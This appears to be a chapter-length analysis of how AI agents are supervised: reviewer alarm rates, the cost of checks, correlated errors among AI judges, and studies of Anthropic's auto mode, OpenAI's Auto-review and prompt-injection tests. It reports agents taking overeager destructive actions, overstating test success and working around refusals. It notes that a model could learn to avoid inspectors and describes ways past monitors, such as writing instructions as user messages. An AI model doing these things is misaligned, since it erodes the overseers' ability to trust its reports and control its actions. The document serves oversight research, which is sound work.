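An automated reviewer can examine every action, but when harm is rare, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose that 10 of the shop's 10,000 monthly actions are harmful, and that the reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode in separate tests. It would catch about 8 of the harmful actions and stop about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

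The proportion depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common harm is to begin with:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in all three rows. But as an agent becomes safer, each alarm is more likely to be false, and the people who handle the alarms have more reason to stop reading them carefully. This is the same problem as approval fatigue, with 48 alarms a month instead of 10,000 requests.

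Alarms that are mostly false can still be very useful. Staff who investigated those 48 alarms would find about eight harmful actions, while a random sample of 48 actions would contain 0.05 on average.

Random checks are also a poor way to find harmful actions the reviewer missed. In this example, the reviewer would allow about 9,950 actions, fewer than two of them harmful, so staff would have to check almost 6,000 to expect to find one. A more practical way to estimate a low miss rate is to give the reviewer harmful actions on purpose and count how many it allows. The result depends on how closely the planted actions resemble real ones.

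### When to check first

A check before an action is worth roughly the chance of harm, multiplied by the share of harmful actions it catches and by the loss it would prevent. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and the check catches 83% of harmful actions. The check is then worth 0.001 × 0.83 × $10,000, or $8.30 per action, if the loss would be $10,000, but only about 4 cents if the loss would be $50.

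If a person earns $30 an hour and takes 30 seconds to approve an action, each approval costs 25 cents. That is worth spending on the $10,000 action but not on the $50 one. With these numbers, human approval breaks even when the potential loss is about $300. An automated reviewer costs less, but false alarms add to its cost. If each false alarm costs the shop $5 in delay, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds 2 cents per action, which is half the value of checking a $50 refund.

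The loss in this calculation should include only what the shop could not recover later. The shop may recover nearly all of a mistaken refund, but it can't undo any of the harm from an email that reveals a customer's address. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends that an accountable person define in advance which actions an agent may take at full speed. The organisation should be able to reverse these actions in time, and people should audit them afterwards. Other actions should wait for approval, and the agent may not take any that can't wait.

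The average loss is a poor guide when one loss could ruin the business. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million costs only $10 on average, but a shop that couldn't survive the loss might pay more than $10 to prevent it. Chatrath and colleagues therefore let a company set a separate limit on its worst losses.

### Can inspections deter an agent?

Spot checks can prevent more harm than they find if they discourage people from trying. Suppose a clerk gains *g* from a violation that nobody sees and loses *p* if an inspector catches it. With inspections at a rate *q*, the clerk can expect to gain (1 − *q*)*g* − *qp*. This falls to zero when:

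*q* = *g* / (*g* + *p*)

If a false refund would earn a clerk $100 and dismissal would cost them $9,900, inspecting 1% of refunds is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. At any higher rate, the clerk would lose money on average by cheating. If inspectors catch only half of the false refunds they examine, the inspection rate has to double.

The same formula applies to arms inspections. Short-notice inspections under the INF Treaty could cover about 15% of the original Soviet sites in a year. At that rate, they would deter a violation at a single site only if the loss from being caught were at least 5.7 times the gain from the violation.

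Game theorists call this an inspection game because the inspector also has a choice. When nobody cheats, the shop is tempted to save money by stopping inspections, but then cheating becomes profitable again. A long clean record is therefore a bad reason to stop inspecting if the inspections kept it clean.

Much of this may not apply to an AI model. Shajari points out that agents do not respond to career prospects or face penalties as employees do. In most of the ways an agent can cause harm, it also isn't weighing gain against risk, so a penalty would not change what it does. An agent that refunds the wrong order has made a mistake, and an overeager agent is trying to help. With a prompt injection, the person to deter is the attacker, who has little to lose if anonymous. As *p* approaches zero, the inspection rate required by the formula approaches 100%.

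Deterrence could matter for an agent that pursues its own goal and plans ahead. If it needs its permissions to reach that goal, losing them would be a penalty. The penalty might be large, since a developer who discovered one violation might retrain every copy of the model. But an agent that expected its operator to replace it soon might have little to lose, and nobody knows how to measure *g* or *p* for a model. Penalties during training also carry a risk, because a model penalised only for the violations that inspectors find may learn to avoid inspectors instead of violations.

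The shop should therefore set its inspection rate based on how much harm it needs to find, and treat any deterrence as a bonus. Penalties have a clearer effect on the people who deploy agents. The manager who sets the refund limit can lose their job over it, and Ghanem argues that people who expect to have to justify a deployment make different choices from the start.

### When two checks share a blind spot

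Two checks that each miss 20% of harmful actions will together miss 4% (20% × 20%) only if they fail independently. Suppose 80 of 100 harmful refunds are obvious and 20 are subtle, and each check misses 5% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones. Each check still misses 20% overall, but about 13 refunds would get past both rather than 4, even if the checks fail independently within each group. A third check of the same kind would reduce the number only to about 10.

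The general formula, which Ghanem adapts from earlier work on software reliability, adds a covariance to the product. For two checks with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂:

chance that both miss = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 9 percentage points, more than twice the product.

The same problem can arise between an agent and its reviewer if they use similar models. Ghanem suggests comparing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors with its miss rate on errors from an independent source. If the reviewer misses a larger share of the agent's own errors, tests with planted errors make it look better than it is.

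Experiments have found shared errors among both programs and AI judges. Knight and Leveson's classic experiment tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random test inputs. These programs also shared many failures, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

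Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among AI judges that chose the better of two answers. Ten judges built on small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. By a standard statistical formula, *n* judges with an average correlation ρ provide as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges, or about 3.5 in this case. Even a unanimous vote of ten is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

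More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together, they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities improve.

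The evidence is mixed on whether buying the second model from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the leading models. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones made its errors more independent, but this did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy. The mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. None of these experiments tested reviewers that approve or block an agent's actions, whose errors could overlap to a different degree.

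A second check is better if it works differently from the first. A refund limit in the payment software doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and neither does a program that compares each refund with the warehouse's record of returned goods. Ghanem prefers checks like these wherever they exist, but they cover only the problems they were written to find. For example, the warehouse's record won't show whether a customer broke a lamp before returning it.

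A person can also provide an independent check, but someone who first reads that the automated reviewer approved a refund is more likely to approve it too. In its spot checks, the shop should hide the reviewer's verdict until the person has reached their own. It should also measure how often the person and the reviewer miss the same planted errors, and measure again after each model update.

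## Controlled tests of human and automated checks

In 2026, Anthropic measured how often people miss a harmful action. It planted one dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts that each of 1,053 people received, and it tested auto mode's reviewer on the same commands.

### One dangerous command per person

A research vendor recruited professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approval prompts. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

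The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
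| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check after auto mode would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. They refused six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's.

The testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous commands. If people who approve without reading also get through more prompts, they would make up more of the testers still answering at prompt 50, which would explain part of the drop.

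### What the comparison leaves open

Anthropic did not publish a matching comparison on harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100% on the dangerous ones. Auto mode probably doesn't block everything, since Anthropic had measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% in March, but that figure came from an earlier version and from the everyday work of Anthropic's own staff.

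We also don't know how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, so we can't tell how many of their 143 refusals came from recognizing danger. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts in everyday work. If the testers refused at a similar rate out of habit, the 5% they caught after 50 prompts is barely more than they would have caught without reading the prompts at all.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no code, passwords or customers of their own to lose, and might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. A developer working on a live database may read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Overeager actions in real work are harder to spot because they look like sensible problem-solving.

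Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, most of the 937 blocks are repeated verdicts on the same text, and the 89% block rate is less certain than it would be with 1,053 different commands.

Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. But to match auto mode, people would have to be about six and a half times as good at catching danger on their own projects as they were in the study, so these objections are more likely to change the size of the gap than its direction. The study provides little evidence about people who read every prompt carefully, because most of its testers evidently did not.

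The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands run, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

### The price of fewer false alarms

Anthropic's results from March are more complete because they include harmless actions and show what each stage of the reviewer contributes. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

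| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage releases about 19 of every 20 harmless calls that the first stage would have blocked, but it also causes the reviewer to miss about two and a half times as many overeager actions and three times as many leaks.

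Suppose again that 100 of the shop's 10,000 monthly actions are harmful. The first stage alone would catch about 93 and stop about 840 harmless actions. With both stages, the reviewer would catch 83 and stop about 40 harmless actions. Adding the second stage would therefore avoid about 800 false alarms a month but let through ten more harmful actions. At the $5 per false alarm assumed earlier, it saves about $390 for each additional miss, so it is worth adding unless the average miss costs more than that. If only 10 actions in 10,000 were harmful, the saving per additional miss would be about $3,900.

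The 17% is the least certain number in the table. It comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, so at the shop anywhere from 9 to 30 of every 100 harmful actions might get through. The leak figure has a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic generated those cases, and real leaks may look different.

The set of overeager actions is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which a reviewer may also find harder to catch. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases when tuning the first stage, which could make the result look better than it would on new cases.

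Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It tried rewording the reviewer's instructions so that loosely related remarks would no longer count as consent, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The August study used clearly dangerous commands, while the March cases came from agents that were trying to help. The increase in the catch rate from 83% in March to 89% in August therefore does not show that auto mode had improved.

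### Auto-review on OpenAI's test cases

OpenAI tested Auto-review mainly on synthetic cases because dangerous actions were too rare in its internal traffic. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack, and 90.2% across all categories, which included destructive deletions and data tampering. They report that most of the additional misses were actions Auto-review rated as not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed.

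Auto-review also caught 96.1% of the cases in the MonitoringBench benchmark, using its hard setting. A case counted as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in the sequence. This measure is generous because the rejected action might come after the harm or be benign.

Trębacz and colleagues ran Auto-review on requests to leave the sandbox, all of which users inside OpenAI had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. They don't publish a false-alarm rate, and some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals, since people sometimes approve dangerous commands. The refusals made up 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox.

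| | Auto mode, March 2026 | Auto-review, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks or leaks caught | 94.3% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories; 90.2% in all |
| Ordinary actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of approved requests to leave the sandbox; 0.07% of all actions |

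The table doesn't show which product is better, even though Auto-review has the better figure in several rows, because each company wrote or collected its own cases and decided which actions counted as dangerous. Anthropic's overeager actions came from real sessions, where consent is often unclear, while violations in synthetic cases may be more obvious. Auto-review also sees only actions that need to leave the sandbox, so its catch rate doesn't measure harm done inside. Even if the cases were equally hard, Auto-review's 90.3% is just inside the range consistent with Anthropic's 52 cases, about 70% to 91%.

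### Attacks written by outside testers

Apollo Research tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

Apollo then repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The stronger reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%.

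The unseen attacks are the better test because Anthropic could prepare for the others. If their miss rate also began at 12%, the two changes would bring it to about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). Anthropic does not state the number of attacks or who paid for the pilot. It also does not give the false-alarm rate after the changes, so the reviewer may have become better at recognizing attacks or just stricter. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

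Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections against both companies' agents. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each ten times per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused the user irreversible harm in real use.

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% for each model |
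| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Auto mode contributed little to the zero attack success rates, because fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's models even with its checks off. The test is more informative about Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%.

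If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate, by the rule of three. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. For a new kind of attack, the relevant sample is closer to 72, which raises the bound to about 4%. A fixed set of scenarios also doesn't test how a real attacker would adapt to the defence. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode later in August, in three of five runs of a case outside the 72 scenarios.

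Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at a lower setting. The 5.83% figure also predates OpenAI's August version of Auto-review.

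### Independent tests of auto mode

No outside group appears to have rerun Anthropic's own cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent check. It stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the tasks were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing leftover files.

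The 128 requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorization (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because it doesn't review edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. Some of these edits had the same effect as a command that the reviewer would have examined.

Even among the 160 actions that did reach it, the reviewer blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so its verdict gave almost no information about whether the user had permitted the action.

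Ji and colleagues say their figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was fundamentally different. They chose requests that leave authorization uncertain, and most real requests probably do not. Uncertain cases are also hard to label. According to besthub.dev, another Claude model judged which actions were authorized, with some human checking. Still, the result fits Anthropic's diagnosis that the reviewer's main weakness is judging consent.

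*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a defence would allow beyond what a task needs. It uses the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that CaMeL's developers used, to generate 10,471 tests of whether a defence would allow a particular tool call. Most of the calls are unnecessary for the task. The scoring gives an unneeded but reversible read a weight of 1 and an irreversible payment to someone else a weight of 27.

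In one task, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment to match, and the correct new amount is 1,200. Auto mode allowed that change and blocked changes to 0 and 0.01. CaMeL blocked all three, including the correct one. Two of the five defences tested left open almost the same amount of unneeded access, but their task completion rates differed by 37 percentage points.

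Because auto mode exists only inside Claude Code, the researchers had to instruct the agent to propose each call. It sometimes refused, so auto mode's score is based on fewer calls. They put the instruction in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. When they put it in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. This fits its design, which treats the user's words as authorization, but it means auto mode offers little protection once someone else can write the user's messages.

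A reviewer can also miss a danger that is not in the text it reads. A command to clean a project may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the instructions in the project's own files. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of tasks for *Shall We Approve?*. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and the same command, but the tool that the command ran was harmless in one task and destroyed a file in the other.

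With six existing systems, 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, reduced this to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless counterparts. Caper runs the command in an isolated workspace, records what changed, and uses a model to check whether the user wanted those effects. If not, it restores the earlier state.

One of the six systems was auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so the test does not measure the product that Anthropic ships. Each system also ran each task only once. Caper's approach works for changes to files but not for actions that software cannot undo, such as sending an email.

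### The same refund, permitted and forbidden

A reviewer that blocks every risky-looking refund may seem safe even if it ignores whether anyone authorized the refund. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, an employee may have authority to issue a refund in one version, while in another a manager has withdrawn that authority.

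Their benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, contains 50 such scenarios with four versions each, two permitted and two forbidden, so a reviewer that always approves or always blocks gets half of the versions right. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 versions and agreed on 186. Jing and colleagues then tested eight guardrails on 160 versions, half of them forbidden.

Only two guardrails got all 160 right, one built on the general model Qwen3.5-27B and the other on OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard. A guardrail built on NVIDIA's Nemotron allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content, allowed 72 of them because the wording of an unauthorized refund isn't offensive or violent.

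The perfect scores were not repeated on a second set of 1,215 requests, which were based on public examples of formal access policies. Policy software supplied the correct answers. The Qwen3.5-27B guardrail was right on 99.1% of the requests, but Safeguard was right on only 84.2% and refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests.

Jing and colleagues also found that a block does not always mean that the reviewer reached a decision. They compared two output formats for a reviewer built on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Both versions stopped all 80 forbidden actions, so their catch rates were the same, but one completed 71 of the 80 permitted actions and the other only ten. The worse version often produced answers that the software could not read, and the software blocked the action each time. These failures accounted for 58 of its 80 apparently correct blocks.

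A second reviewer can help or hurt, depending on what the first one misses. When Qwen3.5-27B reviewed the smaller model's approvals, it stopped 260 of the 261 wrong ones and refused only eight more permitted requests. When Safeguard reviewed Qwen3.5-27B's approvals, it stopped the single wrong approval that remained but refused 171 permitted requests. Refusing that many could be worthwhile to prevent the release of a customer database, but hardly to prevent a mistaken $40 refund.

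The study did not include auto mode or Auto-review. Its cases provide the relevant rules and permissions in writing, while a coding agent's user may say only "clean this up". Good results on AuthorizationPairs therefore show that some models can apply clear evidence of permission. The stress test by Ji and colleagues suggests that unclear evidence is much harder to apply.

### TrustBench's 87%

*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) reports that TrustBench reduced harmful actions by 87% and usually took less than 200 milliseconds. TrustBench combines the agent's stated confidence, corrected for past over- or underconfidence, with checks such as whether the agent's sources exist and are up to date. Using confidence alone reduced harm only slightly. When checks written for one field, such as medicine, were used in another,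 harm rates were 25% to 35% higher in relative terms.

These results are weak evidence about agents that use tools. The test cases came from question-answering datasets on medicine, finance and common misconceptions, and a "harmful action" could be an unsupported statement. The paper gives no case count or confidence interval for the 87% figure. It also describes wrongly blocked actions as minimal in the best-matched tests but gives no rate, so a reader cannot tell how much of the reduction came from blocking more actions overall, harmful or not.

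### When software refuses the agent

Enforced permissions can also block actions that an agent needs. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the effect of such restrictions on 12 coding agents across 89 tasks. They ran each task three times with no restrictions, three times without administrator rights, and three times under a strict policy that also limited network access and made most of the file system read-only. The operating system enforced the limits. Nobody told the agents about them, so an agent discovered a limit only when an action failed.

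The study measured success and cost but not whether agents followed the policy. Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost. Part of the drop in success was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the policy prohibited. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

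The agents rarely gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, and most of the additional failures came from running out of time or giving a wrong answer. In two tasks that the researchers examined closely, the typical cost about tripled, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source code when it could not install one. These workarounds stayed within the policy, but an operator should expect an agent to treat a refusal as an obstacle unless the agent is told that the refusal was deliberate.

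Davidovich and colleagues work for Accomplish AI, which funded the study. They measured the drawbacks of the restrictions but did not test how much protection the restrictions provide.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a smaller experiment, came closer to testing obedience. It gave four coding agents files of written instructions, with or without software that enforced a boundary. With a neutral file and no enforcement, agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With enforcement, the software refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, and no agent crossed the boundary. Agents seldom tried to cross, but only the software guaranteed that an attempt would fail.

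The experiment also compared the agents' final messages with other evidence. In one set of 36 steps, Codex reported every time that its tests had passed. The tests it had added did pass, but hidden tests showed that some of its claims of success were overstated. Another agent attempted a destructive action seven times, then accurately reported that the software had blocked it. The software's log recorded all seven refusals.

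## What data from deployed agents show

The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study had no code or customers of their own to lose. Records of deployed agents don't have that weakness, because they come from real work. But nobody plants dangerous commands in real work and counts the ones people miss, so these records show more about how people supervise agents than about how much harm the supervision prevents.

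### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but nearly all of the work is programming. The API agents do many kinds of work for thousands of customers, but Anthropic could only analyse their tool calls one at a time because it cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session.

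In Claude Code, new users turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without any approval prompts, in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.)

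Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to supervising the agent as it works. Newcomers who approve every step rarely need to interrupt the agent because they can refuse the next step, while people who let it run have to stop it to correct it. If this is right, people who approve fewer actions may still be paying attention.

Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic raises several of them itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may have approved each action only because they hadn't yet changed the setting. And software suits this kind of supervision unusually well, since people can test an agent's code before they release it, while a lawyer has no equivalent test for a contract written by an agent.

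The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, in which case part of the rise reflects who keeps using Claude Code rather than what individuals learn from using it.

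Not every interruption corrects a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons for interrupting, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

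Anthropic's own staff moved in the opposite direction on a related measure, from an average of 5.4 interventions a session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So whether people step in more or less often is a poor measure of how well they supervise. It would help more to know how often they failed to step in when they should have, but neither figure measures that.

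The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns gave people little to supervise. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are a useful extra check, but they won't catch mistakes the agent makes confidently, such as refunding the wrong order.

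### What a million tool calls looked like

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify each from its context. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

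Claude made these estimates, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking them against the underlying customer data. When Anthropic validated the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a company may review its agent's work afterwards or enforce limits in software that Claude could not see. Some of the riskiest calls were probably not real work, and Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

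A particular agent can differ greatly from the average, even if the average is perfectly accurate. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and a sample of calls gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Emails make up 3,000 of the refund agent's 10,000 monthly actions, so at least 30% of its actions are irreversible, nearly forty times the average in the sample.

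Even 0.8% comes to about 8,000 irreversible actions in this sample alone, and about 200,000 calls came from agents with no visible safeguard. The overall shares do not show how many of the irreversible actions were among those 200,000 calls, which is what matters most when deciding which checks can wait.

People were less involved in complex tasks. Claude found a human involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of the calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users.

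Based on these findings, Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends that they focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice. The study also didn't measure harm, so it can't establish whether experienced users are right to stop approving each step.

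### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

By June, many users had arranged to see fewer permission prompts. Sixty-two percent had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

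Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose programming tool such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules, so between a quarter and a half of all users had given the agent nearly unlimited use of the command line.

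The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that remained after users had turned others off. If users' rules had removed mostly routine requests, the remaining prompts should have been riskier on average, and people should have refused more of them. Instead, the approval rate Anthropic reported rose from 93% in March to 97% in August. This is consistent with people approving out of habit, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic does not say whether it counted prompts the same way both times.

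Users rejected plans about 13 times as often as single commands. One likely reason is that a plan usually comes before the work begins, when the user is still thinking about the task, and describes the choices they care about in ordinary language. A request to approve a command comes in the middle of the work, often when the user has turned to something else, and they have to work out what a line of code is for before they can judge it.

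People may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, or because reading it reminded them of something they forgot to mention. The 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans. But they must have read a plan to reject it for either reason.

This suggests focusing human attention on decisions where the person has information that the software lacks. Suppose a courier loses a vanload of the shop's parcels, and the refund agent proposes to refund 300 customers and email each of them. A manager who reads the plan may remember that 40 of these customers have already received replacements. The same manager would probably miss this in 300 separate prompts, each showing one reasonable refund.

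Someone still has to make sure the agent keeps to the plan. The agent might misread the list, or a hidden instruction in a customer's reply might redirect it after the manager has approved the refunds. The shop could load the 260 approved order numbers into its policy engine, which would check each payment and refuse any refund not on the list.

Some engineers already divide their attention this way. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three of Anthropic's customers. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks every review the agent writes of a colleague's code before the agent sends it. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, goes back to approving each tool call when he works on live infrastructure.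 The article is Anthropic marketing, so it is weak evidence of how most customers behave, but the Gusto engineer's habit affects how to interpret the Anthropic comparison discussed next.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10.

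Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower share at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The main weakness is that users chose their own mode. If people return to manual approval when they work on live systems, as the Gusto engineer does, manual sessions will include more chances to delete a live database. Those sessions could contain more serious harm even if the two kinds of approval worked equally well. The bias could go the other way, since people may use auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks. Anthropic does not report adjusting for the type of work. It could remove this bias by assigning sessions to the two modes at random.

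The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the auto mode ones, Anthropic's percentages would mean that about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions contained serious harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse. Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged each kind of session, so readers cannot rule this out.

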